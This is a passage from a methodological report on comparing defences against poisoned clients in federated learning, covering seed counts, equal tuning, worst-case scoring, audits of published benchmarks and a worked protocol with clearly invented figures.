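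Detecting rare collapses takes more runs than estimating an average. If a defence collapses on 20% of seeds, the chance of seeing no collapse is 51% with three runs and 33% with five, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. One collapse in five runs is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 72%.

### When repeats cost too much

Repeating every experiment can take a lot of computation. Testing 17 defences against eight attacks on two splits takes 272 runs with one seed and 4,080 with 15. *FedAdaVR* (2026), which proposes a training method for federations where few clients take part, states that most of its experiments used a single seed because simulating hundreds or thousands of rounds is so computationally demanding. It repeated a few with two or three seeds, mainly on the more difficult splits of CIFAR-10.

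That was a reasonable use of limited resources, since chance is likely to matter most on difficult splits. But the single-seed results have no measure of spread, so they can support only claims of large differences.

A smaller simulation can make repeated runs practical. *MedFL-Stress* used 200 image slices per client and 20 rounds for its five-seed comparison, and found the same direction of effect as in its full-size experiment. The paper leaves the size of the effect to be confirmed at larger scale. Mitra and colleagues used a network with only about 30,000 parameters, and running all 24 of their combinations of attack and aggregation rule took about 41 minutes per seed on one ordinary machine. A small network may not rank defences in the same order as a large one, so the experimenter should repeat at least the main comparison at full size. The experimenter can also reduce computation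 by dropping clearly worse defences after a few seeds and using the remaining runs for the close contenders, as in the staged protocol later in this report.

A few runs are enough when the gap is very large compared with the spread between runs. With 20% fake clients on CIFAR-10, Mozaffari and colleagues report 79.9% accuracy for multi-Krum and 32.5% for the trimmed mean, both with a standard deviation below half a percentage point. Three seeds would be enough to show which rule is better for that data split and attack, but not for others. In the aircraft-engine study, reversing one client's update and scaling it tenfold raised the error under plain averaging from about 17 cycles to 84 on every seed, so more repeats would add almost nothing.

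One verified collapse refutes a claim that a defence always withstands an attack, but a few runs without a collapse are only weak evidence for it. If none of three runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

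## Tuning and scoring rival defences on equal terms

Tuning often gives a new defence an advantage over older ones. Researchers who propose a defence adjust its settings until it works well, while the older defences may run with defaults chosen for another dataset and network. Running more seeds reduces the effect of chance, but it can't remove this advantage, because the advantage is present in every run.

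### Tuned defences and untuned rivals

The table shows invented accuracies under attack for two defences at three values of the server's step size.

| Step size | New defence | Old defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 71% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 75% | 66% |

Both defences reach 75% at their best step size. If the experimenter tunes only the new defence and leaves the old one at a default of 1.0, the new one wins by nine points. Running both at 0.3 is also misleading, because the old defence then wins by four. Many defences change the length of the combined update, for example by clipping, so a step size that suits one may not suit another.

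When Khan and colleagues compared FedSGD with FedAvg, they matched FedSGD's settings to those of earlier defence papers but optimised FedAvg's for accuracy. Some of FedAvg's lead may therefore come from tuning.

Published settings can also make a comparison unfair. When Khan and colleagues re-ran FedRecover on Fashion-MNIST, they couldn't reach the published accuracy with the published learning rate of 0.0003, so they used 0.003. An experimenter who kept 0.0003 could easily have blamed FedRecover for the poor result.

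The learning rate can also affect robustness directly. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, recommends a low server learning rate as a protection in itself. If one defence runs at a lower rate than its rivals, part of its success may come from the rate, so a fair comparison also tests plain averaging at that rate. Several popular attacks and defences did worse in this benchmark than in their original papers. Favourable tuning in those papers could explain this, but so could differences in data or code.

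### An equal tuning budget

A fair comparison gives every defence, including plain averaging, the same opportunity to find good settings.

1. Reserve some data splits, seeds and attacks for tuning. The final comparison uses new splits and seeds, and includes attacks that played no part in tuning.
2. Allow each defence the same number of trials, such as 20, and fix the range of each setting in advance.
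3. Run each trial with and without an attack, and score it on validation data. Choose the settings by a rule fixed beforehand, such as the highest accuracy under the worst tuning attack among settings that lose at most two points of clean accuracy.
4. Freeze the settings before the final comparison. The attacker can then tune its strength against each frozen defence, again with an equal budget.

Scoring defences on separate attacks is important because a defence can overfit to the attacks used for tuning. For example, a norm limit tuned only against sign-flipped updates of ten times the normal length could be far too loose to stop an attack whose updates stay close to honest ones.

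Giving every defence the same number of tuning trials favours those with few settings. Twenty trials cover one setting thoroughly, but testing every combination of three values for four settings takes 81. This advantage is reasonable, since an operator would also have to do the extra tuning. Reporting the best validation score after five, ten and 20 trials can show whether a defence with many settings was still improving.

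For three of their image datasets, Khan and colleagues split each client's data into training, test and validation sets in the ratio 10:1:1. They tuned on the clients' pooled validation data and reported accuracy on the test data. This keeps the test data out of the tuning, but a real server can't pool its clients' data, so an operator might end up with worse settings than theirs.

### Information given to the server

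Some defences also receive information that others don't. In the classification by Zhang and colleagues, Krum, multi-Krum and bucketing need to know the maximum number of malicious clients, FLTrust needs trusted data, and centred clipping and FoolsGold use information from earlier rounds.

Studies can give the same rule different information. Khan and colleagues describe a trimmed mean that drops as many values at each end as there are malicious clients. Zhang and colleagues treat the fraction to drop as a setting and list the trimmed mean among the rules that don't need to know the number of malicious clients.

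An example with ten clients shows how much this can matter. Eight honest clients send 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8, which average 1.05, and two malicious clients send 20.

| Values dropped at each end | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.84 |
| 1 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.20 |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one adds more than two to the result, while overestimating it by one barely changes the result. Overestimating would do more harm if the honest clients were heterogeneous, because the server would discard more honest but unusual values.

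The experimenter should give every defence the same estimate of the number of attackers, and repeat the comparison with estimates that are too low and too high. If 20 out of 100 clients are attackers, testing with estimates of 10, 20 and 30 would show which defences depend on an accurate estimate.

Two further runs help to interpret results for a defence that uses trusted data, such as FLTrust. The first trains a model on the trusted data alone, which no client can poison. If that model reaches 85% accuracy and FLTrust reaches 88%, the clients have added only three percentage points. The second gives a rival defence the same data, for example by adding the server as an extra honest client. If FLTrust's lead then disappears, it probably came from the data and not from the aggregation rule.

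Zhang and colleagues attribute FLTrust's success partly to trusted server data with the same distribution as the clients' data. An operator may have only a small or unrepresentative dataset, so a fair test also includes a run with such data on the server.

### An audit of FLPoison

FLPoison, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, combines 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 settings. It runs them all in one code base, includes plain averaging in its tables of defences, and marks where a defence failed to run. It also measures computing time. DnC, for example, took 735 times as long as plain averaging to combine the updates.

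FLPoison also usefully tests defences against attacks they were not designed for. Multi-Krum was designed for untargeted attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it held the average success rate of backdoors and other targeted attacks to 8.6%. FLTrust had the highest average accuracy under untargeted attacks on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but targeted attacks succeeded against it 46.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.9% under plain averaging. On MNIST, targeted attacks succeeded less often against FLTrust (18.8%) than against multi-Krum (32.5%).

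The FedSGD tests appear to use 24 malicious clients out of 50 (48%), while the tests with local steps use four out of 20 (20%). If so, the larger losses with FedSGD could come from the higher share of malicious clients rather than the algorithm.

FLPoison's own results suggest that the share of attackers could have a large effect. On MNIST, raising it from 10% to 48% lowered accuracy under sign flipping by about 35%. Under the same attack with IID data, the gap between FedSGD and local steps was 30 points. In its test of attacker shares, FLPoison ran both algorithms at the same shares, as a fair comparison requires, but it reports only the average over the two algorithms. A higher share can't explain every difference between them, since ALIE did more harm with local steps on IID MNIST data.

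**Rules outside their limits.** With 24 malicious clients, Krum's guarantee requires at least 51 clients, one more than the FedSGD tests appear to have. Bulyan, which combines Krum's selection with a step similar to the trimmed mean, would need 99, so poor results in these tests don't contradict either guarantee. But Krum also did slightly worse than plain averaging with local steps on IID MNIST data (72.0% compared with 75.1%), where four attackers out of 20 clients are within its limit.

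The trimmed mean's results also look odd. If it dropped 24 values at each end, it would average the middle two of 50, which is practically the same as taking the median. Yet it scored 72.6% on IID MNIST data with FedSGD, while the median scored 91.9%. The trimmed mean most likely dropped fewer values than there were attackers, so its low rank may reflect that setting.

In FLPoison's tests, bucketing scored below plain averaging under model poisoning in all eight combinations of dataset, algorithm and data division. Its average score on MNIST was 38.5%, compared with 62.4% for plain averaging. With four attackers out of 20, the original method's formula sets the bucket size to one, which makes bucketing identical to Krum. But on IID MNIST data, bucketing scored 45.9% and Krum 72.0%. FLPoison therefore probably used larger buckets than the original method allows, so its results are weak evidence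 about the original method.

Zhang and colleagues followed the original papers' settings as closely as they could. On the Dirichlet split, they gave some defences a lower learning rate because these converged slowly. They list those defences only in their code, and the paper doesn't describe equal tuning for the others.

FoolsGold has no results on CIFAR-10, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to unsuitable hyperparameters. DeepSight, a defence against backdoors, has no results for data poisoning on CIFAR-10 and appears to lack one of the four sets for model poisoning there. If each gap covers all the relevant attacks, 96 of the 2,040 settings have no result. DeepSight's average of 52.9% for model poisoning on CIFAR-10 matches the mean of the three sets it has, so it isn't directly comparable with averages over all four. A defence that fails to run needs different settings, but the failure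 doesn't show that an attacker can defeat it.

The paper also mentions no repeated runs, so FLPoison is more useful for finding large effects to test carefully than for ranking defences with similar scores.

### Average and worst-case scores

FLPoison's main tables report either a defence's average over attacks or an attack's average over defences, so readers can't find the worst attack for a given defence. DnC's average on IID MNIST data with FedSGD was 95.1%. That average seems to cover nine runs, so DnC could have scored 98% in eight of them and 72% in the ninth.

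The next table uses invented accuracies to show how an average can reverse a ranking.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 84% | 80% |
| Sign flipping | 40% | 83% | 72% |
| Random noise | 35% | 82% | 72% |
| ALIE | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| MinMax | 59% | 43% | 66% |
| **Average of the four attacks** | **51%** | **72%** | **70%** |
| **Worst attack** | **35%** | **43%** | **66%** |

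Defence A has the better average, but an attacker who knows the server uses it will choose MinMax, against which Defence A does worse than plain averaging. Defence B is 23 points better in the worst case.

The average also depends on which attacks the experimenter includes. Suppose the experimenter added MinSum, which works much like MinMax, and each defence scored the same against MinSum as it did against MinMax. A's average would fall to 66% and B's to 69%, so B would lead on both measures. Adding another simple attack that A resists would instead widen A's lead.

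Averaging a defence's scores across faults is appropriate when nobody chooses the fault to suit the defence, as with broken sensors or accidental labelling errors. Each fault should then be weighted by how often it occurs. A claim of robustness against a deliberate attacker must be based on the defence's worst score.

Adding attacks can lower a defence's worst-case score but never raise it, so two defences are comparable only if they are tested against equally thorough attacks. Random variation between runs also biases the score downwards. If eight attacks do equal harm and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the lowest of eight single runs will on average be nearly three points too low. The experimenter can avoid this bias by using pilot runs to identify the worst attack for each defence, then measuring its effect on new seeds.

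Neither score is enough without clean accuracy and a comparison with plain averaging. In the example, B loses five points of accuracy when nobody attacks. Its expected accuracy would be higher than plain averaging's only if more than about 14% of training runs faced the worst attack for the rule in use. An operator who cannot accept a drop to 35% might choose B even if attacks were much rarer.

Combined scores can hide the same information. For backdoors and other targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues use

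robustness = accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack + 1 − attack success rate

A defence that keeps all of its accuracy but lets a quarter of backdoored inputs succeed scores 1.75, the same as one that loses a quarter of its accuracy and stops the backdoor completely. If the denominator is the defence's own clean accuracy, a defence that lowers accuracy equally with and without an attack loses no points for it.

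### Accuracy for each client and class

Even separate accuracy figures can hide harm to particular clients. In Khan and colleagues' FEMNIST test, an attack on the trimmed mean lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 66%. Clients' own accuracies varied widely with and without the attack, and under attack most were below 66%. This can happen when the clients with the most test images do better than the rest, because they count for more in the overall figure.

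Part of the variation may be measurement error. FEMNIST has about 200 images per writer. If a tenth of them are held out for testing, each client's accuracy is measured on about 20 images and has a standard error of about 11 points when the true accuracy is 66%. Even if the model worked equally well for all 300 clients, the lowest measured accuracy would probably be around 35%. Averaging each client's results over several seeds reduces the error from training, but reducing the rest requires more test images.

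Khan and colleagues also measured accuracy for each class on CIFAR-10, again with the trimmed mean and 100 clients. They compared the usual balanced dataset with an imbalanced one, in which class 0 had 5,000 training images and every other class had 500. Mean class accuracy gives each class equal weight.

| Data | Attack | Overall accuracy | Mean class accuracy | Class 0 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
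| Balanced | None | 70.8% | 70.8% | 75.8% |
| Balanced | Static | 42.7% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| Imbalanced | None | 68% | 52% | 86.2% |
| Imbalanced | Static | 48% | 27% | 64.3% |

On imbalanced data, the attack cuts average accuracy on the nine smaller classes from about 48% to 23%. Overall accuracy hides this loss, and even makes the attacked model look better on imbalanced data, because class 0 makes up so much of the test set.

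The overall figure of 48% under attack may be slightly too high. The attack-free results fit a test set in which class 0 has ten times as many images as each other class, but those proportions would give about 45% under attack. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this difference. The tests also didn't include plain averaging, so they don't show whether the trimmed mean protected the smaller classes or made their losses worse.

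A paper can report results per client and class without printing hundreds of figures. The mean class accuracy, the lowest class accuracy and the average accuracy of the worst-off tenth of clients would show most of the harm described here. The experimenter should compare the same clients under plain averaging and each defence, because some clients have difficult data and score poorly whichever rule the server uses.

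### What a shared library can and cannot fix

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for comparing defences under common conditions. One configuration file sets the data division, training algorithm, attacks, aggregation rules and number of seeds. The library includes rules such as multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and centred clipping, and can combine them with bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing. If researchers publish the configuration file, others can repeat the comparison without guessing its settings.

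ByzFL also adjusts the strength of some attacks to each defence. For ALIE and inner-product manipulation (which sends a scaled reversal of the honest average), it can try a range of strengths against the current honest updates and use the one that moves the aggregation rule's output farthest from the honest average. In the earlier multi-Krum example, this search would choose 0.7 over −10. But the search measures only the immediate shift, so it can miss attacks whose harm builds up over many rounds.

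For each number of attackers and level of heterogeneity, ByzFL records the highest test accuracy reached during training under each attack and reports the lowest of these values, which González and colleagues call worst-case maximal accuracy. This avoids the problem of averaging over attacks but, like any best-round score, hides a later collapse in accuracy. An operator could achieve that score only by stopping training at the best round, which requires reliable test data.

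The metric covers only the attacks the user includes, although González and colleagues describe it as independent of the attack. The sample configuration lists only sign flipping and ALIE, so it would not test a new defence against an attack designed for that defence.

The paper describes no procedure for choosing hyperparameters. The sample configuration uses three seeds and applies the same learning rate and clipping limit to both the median and the trimmed mean. Identical settings make a comparison easy to reproduce, but they can favour one rule, as in the step-size example. Users have to add their own tuning runs and keep them separate from the final test.

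The sample code also gives the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious clients. A user who wants to test a wrong estimate has to set the server's number separately from the attacker's.

An error in a shared library's version of a defence would affect every paper that uses it, so agreement between those papers would not show that the code is correct. FLPoison and ByzFL both include the median, the trimmed mean, multi-Krum and centred clipping. An experimenter can therefore run one of these defences with the same settings in both libraries and investigate any large difference before comparing new defences.

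## A protocol for a fair comparison, worked through

An experimenter who has seen the results can usually find a number of training rounds, an attack or a metric that favours one defence. The protocol below therefore fixes all three before the main runs start.

This example of the protocol is invented, including every accuracy figure. A research team has designed Defence A and compares it with three existing defences, B, C and D, and with plain averaging. The dataset has ten classes of images. Of the 100 clients, 20 are malicious, and the server samples ten clients per round.

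### The order of work

| Step | Choice in the invented comparison | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the deployment | A worst-case claim: A keeps more accuracy than the best existing defence when each faces its most harmful attack | Reading a worst-case loss as a forecast for a real system, or a mild test as proof of robustness |
| 2. Fix the threat model | 20% malicious clients, random sampling, full knowledge; sign flipping, random noise, ALIE, MinMax and an adaptive attack for each rule | Calling a defence robust because the attacks were weak |
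| 3. Fix the splits | IID, Dirichlet 0.5 and Dirichlet 0.1 | Claiming that a defence copes with varied clients after testing it on similar ones |
| 4. Fix the horizon and scores | 900 rounds; mean accuracy over the last 90, with and without an attack; honest clients flagged | Calling a slow attack harmless or a slow defence inaccurate |
| 5. Fix the smallest difference that matters | Three points, with the Dirichlet 0.1 split as the main comparison | Treating a trivial gain as useful, or a non-significant one as proof of equality |
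| 6. Tune | 20 trials per rule on separate seeds, splits and attacks, then a strength sweep for each attack | Crediting the new defence with a gain that came from better settings |
| 7. Screen | Three seeds for every combination | Missing a damaging attack because the average looks good |
| 8. Confirm | Ten fresh seeds for the results that matter most | Mistaking a lucky run for a real lead |
| 9. Report | All settings, every run and the saved files | Applying the result to settings that the test never covered |

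The team states its claim first because the other choices depend on it. If the team wanted to forecast the losses of a phone keyboard service, a 20% attacker share and full attacker knowledge would be the wrong settings, however carefully it carried out the later steps.

The team also decides in advance to compare A with whichever existing defence has the highest accuracy under its worst attack in the Dirichlet 0.1 screening runs.

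### Counting the runs

Five rules, six conditions (five attacks and none) and three splits make 90 combinations. Ten seeds for each would take 900 runs.

A staged design needs fewer runs. The team first screens all 90 combinations with three seeds each, which takes 270 runs. On each split, it then runs every rule with ten new seeds, both without an attack and under the attack that harmed that rule most in screening. This takes 5 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 300 runs, for a total of 570.

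Neither total includes tuning. Running 20 trials per rule, each with no attack and with two attacks reserved for tuning, adds 300 runs on one split. Trying five strengths of each attack once against every rule on every split adds another 375. The whole project takes 1,245 runs with the staged design and 1,575 without it, a saving of 21%, compared with 37% for the main runs alone. The team would need a second dataset to make claims beyond the first, and adding one would roughly double both totals.

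With only three seeds, screening in the lower-compute design can pick the wrong attack as the worst. Suppose two attacks reduce a defence's average accuracy to 50% and 52%, and single runs vary independently with a standard deviation of three points. Screening would then pick the milder attack about 21% of the time, making the defence's worst-case accuracy look two points too high.

Missing a rare collapse is a more serious error. Suppose an attack leaves a defence at 66% on four seeds in five and at 10% on the fifth, for an average of 55%. With the three screening seeds, there is a 51% chance that none collapses, in which case the attack appears to leave the defence at 66%. With ten seeds, that chance is 11%.

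The team can reduce the first risk by also carrying forward the second-worst attack whenever it comes within three points of the worst. This adds at most 150 runs, for a total of 720. It doesn't help much with rare collapses, because an attack that looked mild in screening never reaches the second stage.

The staged design also leaves most attacks with only three seeds. It can't confirm, for example, that D does worse than plain averaging under MinMax, because plain averaging is tested against that attack only in screening. To make such a claim, the team has to run both rules under the attack on fresh seeds.

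### Screening

The table shows the invented screening results for the Dirichlet 0.1 split, as average accuracy over three seeds. Bold marks the worst attack for each defence.

| Rule | No attack | Sign flipping | Random noise | ALIE | MinMax | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 76% | 10% | 10% | 24% | 46% | 10% |
| A | 74% | 70% | 71% | 52% | 60% | **49%** |
| B | 72% | 66% | 68% | 61% | 63% | **59%** |
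| C | 71% | 62% | 66% | **47%** | 55% | 51% |
| D | 69% | 60% | 64% | 45% | **38%** | 43% |

Three of the five attacks reduce plain averaging to random guessing, so any of the three can serve as its worst attack. The other two also damage it seriously, so all five are meaningful tests of the defences.

Of the existing defences, B has the best worst-case result, so the team compares A with it. Against both A and B, ALIE comes within three points of the adaptive attack, so the team also runs ALIE on the fresh seeds. There it again does slightly less harm than the adaptive attack, leaving A at 52.9% and B at 60.8%.

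### Results on fresh seeds

Each of the ten fresh seeds changes the initial weights, the data split, the malicious clients and the sampled clients. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible. They measured each source separately on five non-federated tasks, with 200 runs per source. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much.

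| Split | A, no attack | B, no attack | A, worst attack | B, worst attack | B's lead under attack (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 84.1% | 82.6% | 77.9% | 78.3% | 0.4 (−0.9 to 1.7) |
| Dirichlet 0.5 | 80.2% | 78.5% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 3.1 (1.2 to 5.0) |
| Dirichlet 0.1 | 74.3% | 72.2% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 8.0 (5.9 to 10.1) |

In the main comparison, B's leads on the ten seeds were 7.2, 11.5, 5.1, 9.0, 10.4, 4.3, 12.6, 8.1, 3.9 and 7.9 points. Their standard deviation is 3.0, so the 95% interval for the mean lead is 8.0 ± 2.262 × 3.0/√10, or about 5.9 to 10.1 points. The team's claim about A is therefore wrong on this split. However, when nobody attacks, plain averaging reaches 76.1%, about four points more than B.

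Bouthillier and colleagues also advise against judging by average scores alone. They would require one algorithm to have a high enough probability of beating the other in a single run. Here B won all ten pairs, so its chance of winning on a new seed is above 74% at the 95% confidence level.

The intervals leave out variation from tuning, because the team tuned each rule only once and a second search might have found other settings. Bouthillier and colleagues found that tuning added about as much variation as the initial weights. Repeating the search for each of the ten seeds would take 3,000 tuning runs here. As a compromise, Bouthillier and colleagues suggest tuning once and randomising everything else. In their tests, this came closer to the ideal experiment than varying fewer sources did, and it took about a fiftieth of the computation the ideal would need.

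### How a short test picks the other defence

Suppose the team had instead run each defence once, for 50 rounds, on the Dirichlet 0.1 split under its adaptive attack.

| Test | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, round 50 | 52% | 43% | A leads by 9 points |
| Ten runs, round 50 | 50% | 44% | A leads by 6 points |
| Ten runs, rounds 811–900 | 50.7% | 58.7% | B leads by 8 points |

The middle row shows the ten confirmation runs' scores at an earlier round, so it needs no extra computation. It shows that A's nine-point lead came partly from luck but mostly from stopping early. In this example, B clips updates tightly and learns slowly, while A learns fast but lets a small bias through in every round.

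More seeds alone would not have corrected the mistake, because ten runs of 50 rounds would have estimated A's early lead precisely and made the team more confident in the wrong defence.

### What each result permits the team to write

| Invented result | Permitted wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| One run, round 50: A leads by 9 | "A was ahead of B after 50 rounds in one run." | "A is more robust than B." |
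| Dirichlet 0.1: B leads by 8.0 (5.9 to 10.1) | "On this dataset and split, with 20% malicious clients, B kept more accuracy than A under the worst attack we found for each." | "B is the most robust defence." |
| Dirichlet 0.5: B leads by 3.1 (1.2 to 5.0) | "B did better, but the gain may be too small to matter." | "B is better by a useful margin." |
| IID: B leads by 0.4 (−0.9 to 1.7) | "Any average difference is probably below three points." | "A and B are equally good." |
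| No collapse in B's ten attacked runs | "B did not collapse in ten runs; its true collapse rate could still be as high as 26%." | "B never collapses." |
| A flags 4% of honest updates when nobody attacks | "A flagged 4% of honest updates, and 31% of those from the worst-affected tenth of clients." | "A rarely affects honest clients." |

The team named only the Dirichlet 0.1 result as its main comparison, so the paper should call the results on the other two splits exploratory. If the team had made its claim about IID data instead, it could have reported only that A and B were about equally good there.

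### A one-page reporting table

This table would accompany the results. The right-hand column shows how the team would fill it in.

| Item | Entry for the invented comparison |
|---|---|
| Claim | Worst-case accuracy of A against the best existing defence; three points matter |
| Federation | 100 clients; ten sampled at random per round; no dropouts |
| Data | Ten-class images; IID and class-by-class Dirichlet splits at 0.5 and 0.1; average label distance 0, 0.46 and 0.71; range of images and classes per client |
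| Attacker | 20 clients, chosen anew for each seed; knows the rule, its settings and all honest updates |
| Attacks | Five, with the range of strengths tried and the strength used against each rule |
| Training | FedAvg; network, local epochs and batch size; constant step sizes; 900 rounds |
| Server's information | An estimate of two malicious clients per round; no trusted data |
| Tuning | 20 trials per rule; ranges searched; tuning attacks; rule for choosing the settings |
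| Seeds | 1–3 for screening, 101–110 for confirmation; the sources of chance that each one changes |
| Accuracy | Mean over rounds 811–900 for every run, with and without an attack; collapses; worst-off tenth of clients; lowest class |
| Flags | Per-round rate, share of honest clients ever flagged and share removed; miss rate under attack |
| Cost | Computing time, memory, storage and data sent per round |
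| Files | Splits, lists of malicious and sampled clients, accuracy curves, settings and code |

Attack strength needs its own entry because an attack's name is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Dang and colleagues cite tests of centred clipping on IID CIFAR-10 data with 25% malicious clients. Under inner-product manipulation, accuracy was 77.8% at one strength and 10.0% at a much greater one. They present these results alongside those of a second study of the same defence, but warn against comparing them because the two studies used different data splits, numbers of attackers and measures.

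A defence can do well on accuracy and still need too many resources to be practical. When Khan and colleagues tested FedRecover on MNIST, storing every client's updates over 1,000 rounds took about 200 gigabytes, and a larger model or more clients would need much more.

### A checklist for reading a published comparison

| Question | What a reader can conclude if the answer is missing |
|---|---|
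| How did plain averaging do under the same attacks? | The model stayed accurate, but the defence may not be the reason |
| How different were the clients? | The result may hold only for similar clients |
| How strong were the attacks, and did one target this defence? | The defence withstood those particular attacks |
| How many rounds were there, and had the curves levelled off? | The ranking holds at the round scored |
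| How many seeds were there, and what did they change? | Only very large gaps mean much |
| Did the rivals get equal tuning and information? | One set of settings beat another |
| How many honest clients did the defence flag without an attack? | The defence may exclude some clients even if average accuracy is high |
| Did the averages include collapsed runs? | The defence's typical accuracy may be lower than reported |

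If a paper leaves out a detail, readers should claim less for its defence, but they shouldn't conclude that the defence fails. Some missing details matter less than others. An unreported seed is unlikely to explain a 50-point difference between two defences under the same attack, but poor tuning of the competing defence easily could.

*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller details than most defence papers, so it is a good paper to try the checklist on. The defence it proposes protects a form of federated learning that gives more weight to clients for whom the model does badly. The server holds 20 trusted labelled examples per class and uses them to distinguish these clients' large updates from malicious ones.

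The main comparison covers four datasets, seven attacks, seven rival methods and five random seeds, which the paper lists. It includes a version with no defence. For each seed, it averages accuracy over the last ten rounds and takes the lowest result across the attacks. On CIFAR-10, this worst-attack accuracy averaged 73.9% for FUSE and 43.8% for FLTrust, its strongest rival. FUSE was ahead on all five seeds, and the 95% interval for its lead was 20.2 to 37.8 points, so a different choice of seeds is unlikely to reverse the result.

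The checklist also shows three limits to the evidence. The main comparison uses only one level of heterogeneity, a Dirichlet split at alpha = 1. Every attacked round has ten honest clients and four malicious ones, and the server can reject up to four updates, so the number of attackers never exceeds the number of updates the server can reject. The seven attacks all predate FUSE, although the paper tests an adaptive attack separately.

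The last question on the checklist matters most for AGNews, a set of news stories in four topics. Sun and colleagues report a worst-attack accuracy there of 77.8% for FUSE and 64.4% for Krum, the best rival. But FUSE's figure averages only the four seeds that reached the end of training, while Krum's covers all five. If FUSE's fifth run had ended at 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, its average would be about 67%, and its lead would shrink from 13 points to less than three. Readers can notice this problem only because the paper gives the number of completed seeds beside each score.

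### How published recommendations compare

Three of the works already discussed give advice on how to test attacks or defences.

| Choice | Khan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Dang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Tasks of varying difficulty, including language | Images, text and tables, with suitable networks for each | Public splits or naturally divided data |
| Heterogeneity | Real federated data, or uneven splits | Uneven data, unequal devices and unreliable connections together | Several levels, with the method and a direct measure reported |
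| Training | A fast-converging algorithm | FedAvg as the default | Vary how clients synchronise |
| Attacker share | Realistic limits in large federations; 20% in most of their own tests | 1–10%, sampled at random | Vary the share and how often attackers take part |
| Attacks | The strongest known, plus adaptive ones | No access to honest updates and no scaling | A standard set, with results for different attacker shares |
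| Scores | Accuracy per client and per class | Mean and variation over the last tenth of rounds | Clean accuracy, attack success, differences between clients, and running costs |
| Seeds | No advice | No advice; "variance" is between rounds of one run | Report and release them; no number given |

All three reject tests that rely on one easy image dataset and similar clients. They also call a single accuracy figure insufficient, but recommend different additional figures.

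The main disagreement is over how strong an attacker to assume, and the first step of the protocol determines which advice applies. The invented team makes a worst-case claim, so it follows Khan and colleagues. An operator choosing a defence for one service would start from the settings of Chen and colleagues and, as they recommend for providers, replace these with figures from its own clients.

Dang and colleagues partly avoid the conflict by asking for results across a range of attacker shares. A curve from 1% to 20% would serve both kinds of reader, but each extra share adds another set of runs. The team could limit the extra runs by varying the share only for A, B and plain averaging on the main split.

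None of the three specifies how many times to repeat a run, how to choose the number of rounds or how large a difference should count. Their advice also doesn't include an equal tuning budget or a count of honest clients flagged when there is no attack. Researchers could therefore follow all of it and still reach the same wrong conclusion as in the invented 50-round test.

### A version for small budgets

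A team that can't complete 570 runs should narrow its claim before shortening training. One reduced design compares only the new defence, the strongest existing one and plain averaging. It tests each under sign flipping, ALIE, an adaptive attack and no attack, on an IID split and a Dirichlet 0.1 split.

Screening with two seeds takes 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 runs. Confirmation on the Dirichlet split takes another 3 × 2 × 5 = 30, since each rule is run with five fresh seeds under no attack and under its worst attack. The total is 78 runs, plus a smaller tuning budget that is still equal for every rule.

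With five pairs and the same standard deviation of 3.0, the 95% interval extends about 3.7 points on either side of the average. The eight-point lead in the invented comparison would still be clear, but a three-point lead would not. If a collapse happens on one seed in five, two screening seeds will miss it 64% of the time, so the paper should make no claim about rare failures. The IID results come from only two seeds and mainly show whether heterogeneity causes a large change.

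A smaller network or dataset saves computation without cutting the number of rounds. The small aircraft-engine study by Mitra and colleagues also ran for only 50 rounds, but that may be too few for other tasks. A team that copies this number should check that every curve has levelled off by round 50.

Shared code, including the libraries from Zhang and colleagues and González and colleagues, also saves work. The González library, ByzFL, plots accuracy over the rounds for each attack, so a team can replace its best-round score with an average over the final rounds. For a deployment test, TFLlib, the library from Chen and colleagues, can simulate slow devices and lost updates.

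If even 78 runs are too many, the team can drop screening and compare the two defences on one split, under the adaptive attack and under no attack. With five seeds this takes 20 runs, and one run of plain averaging in each condition brings the total to 22. The team can then report which defence did better against the attack designed for it, but not which has the better worst case.
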